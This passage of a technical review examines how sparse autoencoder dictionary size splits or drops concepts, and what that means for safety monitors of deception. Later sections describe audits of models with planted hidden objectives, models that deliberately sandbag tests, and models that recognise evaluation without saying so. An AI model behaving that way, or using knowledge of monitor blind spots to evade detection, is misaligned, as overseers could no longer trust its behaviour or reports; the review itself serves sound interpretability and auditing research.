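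The researchers computed a direction for each value of each variable by averaging the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average. Replacing one value's direction with the other's for the position variable gave the same prediction as a real change of position more than 80% of the time. So for this task, a single variable with two values captures most of what later layers use.

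SAEs trained on the same task split position into ten or more latents with no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues describe this case in their survey. When Makelov and colleagues changed the random seed or the training data, the latents were still more similar than expected by chance, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

They also found over-splitting in artificial data made of two round clouds of points. With enough latents and a suitable random initialisation, an SAE could reach a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud. This held for any L1 penalty strength, even with unlimited data, which agrees with Dorrell's result that sparsity training rewards splitting.

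The same SAEs also mostly missed a variable that affected the model's answer. In one attention head, the two names had about equally large effects on the answer, but the directions for the repeated name were slightly shorter. The SAEs learned latents for many of the other names but few for the repeated ones. When the researchers partly removed the longer directions from the activations, more of the missing latents appeared. So the SAEs were biased towards the variable with the larger activations.

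Merging by effect might repair the split position variable. Changing two to six latents was enough to edit position with these SAEs, which suggests that the fragments carry position information. A direct test would replace one fragment with another from the same position value and check whether the model's answer stays the same. But merging can't recover the missing names, because the dictionary has few latents for them.

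#### Reading effects from the weights

Testing every pair of latents this way would take a lot of computation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses only the weights to estimate what latents do. It compares each latent's encoder direction with the model's input tokens and its decoder direction with the output tokens. It also calculates how the latent would affect attention in the next layer.

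In attention, each token has a query, which determines what it looks for, and a key, which determines what it offers to other tokens. If latent $i$ produces the query $q_i$ and latent $j$ the key $k_j$, their score in one attention head is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors. A softmax then turns each query's scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Liu and Deng call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten keys. Switching off a specialist typically changed that head's attention at least 43 times as much as switching off a comparable latent, so the weights do predict real effects.

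By this test, 53.8% of the latents in SAEs for Gemma-2-9B were query specialists, but only 9.75% in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama dictionaries had twice as many latents, and Liu and Deng suggest feature splitting as one reason for the gap. They argue that if a latent holds only a fraction $\alpha$ of a direction, its score is $\alpha s_{ij}$.

That argument leaves out normalization. Liu and Deng's method rescales every direction before scoring it, which would cancel $\alpha$. Splitting can still lower the score if it changes a latent's direction. Suppose a latent scores 13 with one key and 0 with the other 16,383, so that key gets 96% of the attention. If a split leaves the latent 45 degrees away from the direction the head reads, and the component outside that direction doesn't affect the score, the score falls to about 9.2 and the key's share of attention falls to 37%.

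But even if nothing splits, doubling the dictionary's size also lowers the share from 96% to 93%, below the 95% cutoff, because there are more keys to compete with. Liu and Deng list this competition among their other explanations, so the gap between the two models doesn't measure how much splitting occurred.

Latents with similar scores would be natural candidates for merging, but weights can suggest effects that never happen. Turner and colleagues point out that a large weight can connect two components that are never active together on real text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused over millions of tokens. The scores also cover only the next attention layer, and latents that affect that layer similarly might affect a later one differently.

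#### Alike for which task?

Tigges and colleagues group activations by effect, but for neurons instead of latents. They trace which parts of the network drive a neuron on different inputs and which parts use its output, then cluster these circuits into "modes". One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. This method uses evidence about what the network does, which ordinary clustering rules lack, but someone still has to decide how different two circuits must be to count as separate modes.

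A vector's effect can also depend on its strength and on which other vectors are added with it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Two latents could therefore have the same effect at one strength and different effects at another. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary latents do.

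The choice of task matters most. If two latents must have identical effects on all text, almost none will merge, because nearly any difference in direction changes some output slightly. Many more will merge if they only have to match on one task, but the result may not hold elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues studied one task in one model and acknowledge that quite different variables might describe it equally well. None of the other sets of variables they tried worked better, and one more flexible set ended up approximating the original directions. They also note that the fragments may not be a failure, since a single position variable might not belong to the sparsest description of the activations.

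## What granularity means for auditing safety-relevant concepts

Whether two latents count as one unit depends on the task, and a safety audit can involve several tasks that place different demands on a dictionary. An auditor may want to know when a model is deceiving its users, what else it represents that might be dangerous, or whether it lacks some worrying concept.

To monitor a known concept such as deception, an auditor flags the inputs where it is present. The ideal latent for this is exactly as broad as the concept, so that it is active in every case of deception and almost nowhere else. An auditor searching for unknown concepts instead looks through the latents to learn what the model represents. Narrow latents are often better for this because they show more specifically what the model is doing.

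Claiming that a concept is absent from a model requires a dictionary that leaves nothing out. Completeness therefore matters more than granularity for such claims, and no existing method can establish that a dictionary is complete. Stitching, for example, can only show that one dictionary lacks something that another has.

### Concepts without a latent

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts had their own latents in the three SAEs they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave Claude a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

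Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the one with 34 million latents had large gaps. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the search missed any latent outside the top five.

Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. They tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. In the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an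 even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

The frequencies are approximate because the researchers counted them by searching for each name, so the count for the metal lead includes other uses of the word. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Claude's, so the results can't show whether it is a concept's frequency in the SAEs' text or in Claude's that matters. The difference is important to an auditor because, if the SAE's training text is what counts, adding text rich in the concept might produce a latent for it without a larger dictionary.

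The same SAEs had latents for many safety-relevant concepts, including deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias, backdoors in code and bioweapons production. Changing the activations of such latents changed Claude's output. But Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of these latents, since knowing about lies is different from lying.

The frequency rule makes this warning more important. Deception is common in novels and news reports, so a latent for it is easy to find, but an AI model deceiving its own user is a much rarer subject. If it came up once in 100 million tokens of the SAE's training text, then under the rule a dictionary would need about 100 million live latents to have one for it, eight times as many as the largest dictionary had.

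#### Why a missing latent doesn't mean a missing concept

The London boroughs show that a model can have detailed information about a concept even when its dictionary has no latent for it. The activations may still carry that information in a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City. An auditor who searched the latents' descriptions for "New York City" would not find either of them.

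The concept may also lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The Claude SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. They also covered only one layer, halfway through the model, so they could miss anything that Claude represents only in earlier or later layers.

A larger dictionary would help with some of these problems, but it tends to split concepts that a smaller one already covers. The smallest Claude dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, which had no counterpart among the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary. An auditor who trains a larger SAE to find a rare form of deception may therefore also split a general deception latent that was already useful.

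### What splitting does to a monitor

Suppose an auditor screens a million inputs, 100 of which involve deception. Each deception latent gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the other inputs. The auditor can flag an input when one chosen latent is active or when any of the deception latents is active.

| Latents that share the concept | Latents watched | True cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
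| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 | 33 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 30 | 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 30 | 100 | 30,000 | 0.3% |

Even with the single broad latent, only 9% of the flagged inputs involve deception, because such cases are rare. Once the concept splits into 30 latents, the auditor must either miss 97 of the 100 cases or review about 30,000 inputs to find them all.

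The table assumes that the latents divide the true cases equally, with no overlap and none missed, and that their false alarms all fall on different inputs. If the false alarms were independent, a few would fall on the same inputs, and 30 latents would falsely flag about 29,600 inputs instead of 30,000.

The assumption that matters most is that a narrow latent has as many false alarms as a broad one. If the broad latent's 1,000 false alarms were simply divided among the 30 narrow ones, watching all 30 would give the same 9% precision as before. In general, if $m$ latents each have a false-alarm rate $f$ and together catch a share $r$ of $T$ true cases among $N$ inputs, the precision is about

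$$\frac{rT}{rT + m f N}$$

so what matters is the total false-alarm rate, $mf$. An auditor can measure this directly and doesn't need to guess how splitting affects it.

False alarms may be more common than a latent's name suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that researchers name latents after the examples that activate them most strongly. The "Golden Gate Bridge" latent, for instance, is active mostly on inputs unrelated to the bridge. Counting only strong activations would remove many of these false alarms, but would also miss true cases where the latent is weakly active.

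The first row may also be too optimistic, because a broad latent that survives in a larger dictionary can still lose cases to absorption. In one of the SAEs that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained on Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-2, the latent for words starting with "a" was active on only 24% of words starting with "ab". A deception latent that caught 24 of the 100 cases, with the same false-alarm rate, would have a precision of about 2%. A Matryoshka SAE might reduce this problem, though most of the evidence comes from the first-letter test.

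Flagging an input whenever any latent is active is also a crude rule. With enough labelled examples, the auditor could train a classifier that weights each latent separately, so that latents with many false alarms count for less. But the auditor would still have to decide which latents to include.

### How many latents stand for one concept?

One approach is to assume a typical number. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant, the characters it plays and the characters in stories it writes. They used SAEs with about 65,000 latents and wanted to keep only the latents characteristic of these settings.

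Danilov and colleagues kept latents that were active on at least 40% of samples at a given position between the user's turn and the model's. Requiring activity on nearly every sample would have been too strict, since several latents might share one feature. The researchers assumed that an average of about 2.5 latents share a feature. If those latents divide the samples equally, each is active on $1/2.5$, or 40%, of them.

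They used a higher threshold for the words "you" and "I", which occur about twice in each sample that contains them. A latent that is active on 40% of occurrences will be active at least once in a sample with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^2 = 0.64$$

which they rounded down to 60%.

The figure of 2.5 comes from measurements on other SAEs, where averages ranged from about 1.5 to 3. Danilov and colleagues call it a heuristic because nobody has measured splitting in the SAE they used. It is also an average, so some features will split into more latents. If four latents divided a feature equally, each would be active on 25% of samples, and the filter would discard all four. With eleven latents, as for San Francisco, the threshold would have to be about 9% to keep them.

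Losing a few features this way may do little harm in a study of typical latents. In an audit, the same filter would tend to lose the concepts that had split the most, and the auditor would have no sign that anything was missing.

Splitting also makes it harder to test what a latent does. Danilov and colleagues found that switching off a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it, and suggest that other latents carrying the same information compensated. They therefore strengthened or reversed each latent's direction and looked for consistent changes in the model's text.

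This test has the opposite weakness, because directions that represent nothing in particular can also pass it. The researchers tried 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 of them had consistent effects. Most of those effects didn't fit any of the study's categories, so the type of change was more informative than whether the text changed.

#### Choosing the number for each concept

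Instead of assuming one number for every concept, Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, chooses it separately for each. The method starts from labelled examples, in this case parts of generated images that do or don't show an object such as a bird or a horse. It works as follows:

1. Rank the latents by how much larger a share of the total activity they have on the concept than on other concepts.
2. Train a classifier that uses all the SAE's latents and measure its accuracy on held-out examples.
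3. Find the smallest number of top-ranked latents, up to 64, that gives at least 95% of that accuracy.

The number can then grow with the dictionary if a concept splits. Baker tested the method only on an image model, but the same steps would work for text.

But accuracy is the wrong measure for a rare concept. In the example with 100 true cases in a million inputs, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, so a single useless latent would pass the 95% test. Baker's images avoid this problem because the object fills a large part of many of them. An auditor could instead require 95% of the full classifier's recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

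A set of latents that is large enough to detect a concept may not contain everything the model uses to represent it. When Baker suppressed the selected latents, with the strength also set automatically, the object disappeared from only 68% of the images. Tuning the strength on generated images raised this to 83%. Tuning the number of latents and the strength together required more computation but reached 94%. Part of the failure therefore came from using the wrong strength. Later layers and the text prompt can also restore the object, so we can't infer from the remaining failures how many latents the method missed.

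### Probes for known concepts

An auditor with labelled examples of deception could train a linear probe on the model's raw activations instead of using the dictionary. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises two large comparisons of these approaches. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on Gemma-2-9B's activations. This was also true when labels were scarce or noisy, or when one answer was much more common than the other.

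Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. The SAE detected them less well than four simpler methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE at making a model's output include a chosen concept.

One reason for the detection results is that an SAE's output can't contain more information about a token than the activations it was computed from. Another is that a probe's granularity depends on its training examples, so choosing a larger dictionary can't split it. An auditor who wants one detector for 30 kinds of deception can label examples of all 30 and train one probe.

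An auditor who trains a probe to detect deception has to choose the granularity when labelling the examples, by deciding whether a white lie or a misleading omission counts as deception. The probe can also miss kinds of deception that differ from its examples. If all the examples show a model that was told to lie, good results on similar cases don't guarantee that the probe will detect a model that deceives for its own reasons.

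### Dictionaries for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are much more useful when the researcher can't name the concept in advance. A probe needs examples of a specific concept, while an SAE produces a list of candidates without needing labelled examples. The researcher can then look for latents that predict an outcome or are active during a behaviour.

One of their examples comes from work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude writes poetry. Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" and whose second ended with "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active just after the first line, which suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme before starting the second. A latent for animals in general would have made this sign of planning much harder to see.

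False alarms also do less harm in a search, because once a latent has led the researcher to a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and check whether the pattern is real. Movva and colleagues used SAEs this way on human ratings of chatbot responses, the kind of data developers use to train models, and found that people often preferred toxic responses. It doesn't matter much if the latent missed some of those responses.

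But very narrow latents can also make a search harder. Suppose a researcher ranks latents by how strongly their activity correlates with some bad behaviour. If a rare concept splits equally into $m$ latents that are never active together, each one's correlation with the behaviour is only about $1/\sqrt{m}$ times that of a single latent for the whole concept. With 30 latents, that is about 18%. All 30 could fall below the researcher's cutoff, even if a single latent for the concept would have ranked near the top. It therefore makes sense to search a smaller dictionary as well as the largest one.

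The distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't settle how useful SAEs are for safety. Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts, and mention newer studies where SAEs did better on tasks involving them. Safety researchers can already name deception and power-seeking, but they often can't name the particular form these will take, such as which goal a model is pursuing or what makes it behave differently when tested. An audit may therefore need an SAE to find the concept and a probe to detect it afterwards.

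### Audits in 2025 and 2026

One way to test SAEs as auditing tools is to plant a problem in a model and see whether people can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using techniques that included SAEs, attempts to provoke unusual behaviour and analysis of the training data. The teams didn't know the objective in advance, so they couldn't have trained a probe for it.

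*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a similar game to study models that deliberately underperform on tests. Here, the auditors knew what they were looking for but still couldn't reliably identify the underperforming models. Probes were more promising than methods that looked only at the models' output, but behaviours the opposing team had trained into the models could mislead simple probes.

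Developers have also used SAEs on models they were about to release. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic's researchers looked for SAE latents that had become more active on their safety tests over the course of training, and several of these responded to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing representations of this kind made the model misbehave more often in some tests.

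This finding doesn't depend on the dictionary being complete or having the right width. If a latent for suspicious content is active during a test and suppressing it changes the model's behaviour, the auditor has learned something even if the dictionary divides the concept oddly. Finding no such latent would have been much harder to interpret, because the concept might have been missing from the dictionary or spread over many weak latents.

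#### From latents to written descriptions

More recent audits have used tools without a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another reconstructs the vector from that description. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

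Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It helped reveal cases where Claude believed someone was evaluating it but didn't say so. The researchers then checked these cases with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those with the baseline methods, and some succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

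The user of such a tool doesn't have to choose a dictionary size, but the descriptions still have a granularity, and nothing fixes it. One description might mention an animal where another mentions a labrador. Anyone counting how often a concept occurs also has to decide which wordings refer to the same thing. Written descriptions don't make it easier to establish that a concept is absent either, because a description may omit deception even when the model represents it.

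#### Research priorities

The teams that did much of the early work on SAEs have also changed their priorities. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research after the disappointing results on known concepts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

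Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now puts more effort into research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning may reveal less. Another is the growing need to investigate incidents in which models have misbehaved.

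Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Research on SAEs also continues. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes work by Der, Kamath and Thompson on "turn-averaged" SAEs, and describes SAEs as a valuable tool.

These changes make a complete list of a model's features less urgent for safety teams. A team can use a monitor for one behaviour without such a list, as long as it knows how many cases the monitor misses.

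### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that an auditor reviews every input flagged by the deception latents and finds no real deception. This doesn't show that the model lacks the concept or could never deceive anyone. It does put a limit on how often deception occurred, but that limit depends on the monitor's recall $r$. If the auditor screened $N$ representative inputs, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about

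$$\frac{3}{rN}$$

With a million inputs and perfect recall, the limit is 3 cases per million. If the auditor watches only one of three latents that share the concept equally, the limit is 9 per million. With one of 30, it is 90 per million, close to the rate of 100 per million in the earlier example.

This calculation assumes the recall is known, but in practice the auditor has to estimate it from labelled cases, and there may be few of them. If the monitor catches 20 out of 20 cases, its true recall could still be as low as 86% at the same level of confidence. The labelled cases must also resemble the ones the auditor is worried about. A monitor could catch every lie in a set of role-playing exercises and still miss a model that deceives people in a different way.

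### What an auditor should report

An audit that uses an SAE should report the dictionary's width and L0, along with the number of live latents, which was the better guide to coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet. It should also report which layer the SAE covers and what text it was trained on, since a concept that is rare in that text may have no latent.

For each concept, the most useful figure is recall on labelled cases that the auditor didn't use to choose the latents, together with the false-alarm rate. The audit report should also state how many latents the auditor chose and how. A probe trained on the same labels is a good comparison. If the probe catches 90% of cases and the latents catch 40% at the same false-alarm rate, the activations contain information that the chosen latents miss.

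The auditor should repeat the measurement at several dictionary sizes and choose the latents again each time. If recall falls for the best single latent as the dictionary grows but holds steady for a larger set of latents, the concept has probably split or been absorbed, and the auditor should monitor the whole set. If recall falls even for a classifier that uses all the latents, the problem is probably the SAE's reconstruction or its training.

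Varying L0 at a fixed width is also worthwhile, because too low an L0 can make a broad latent miss cases too, as it seems to have done with the "a" latent. An auditor who compared only widths might blame the dictionary's size for a problem that a higher L0 would fix.
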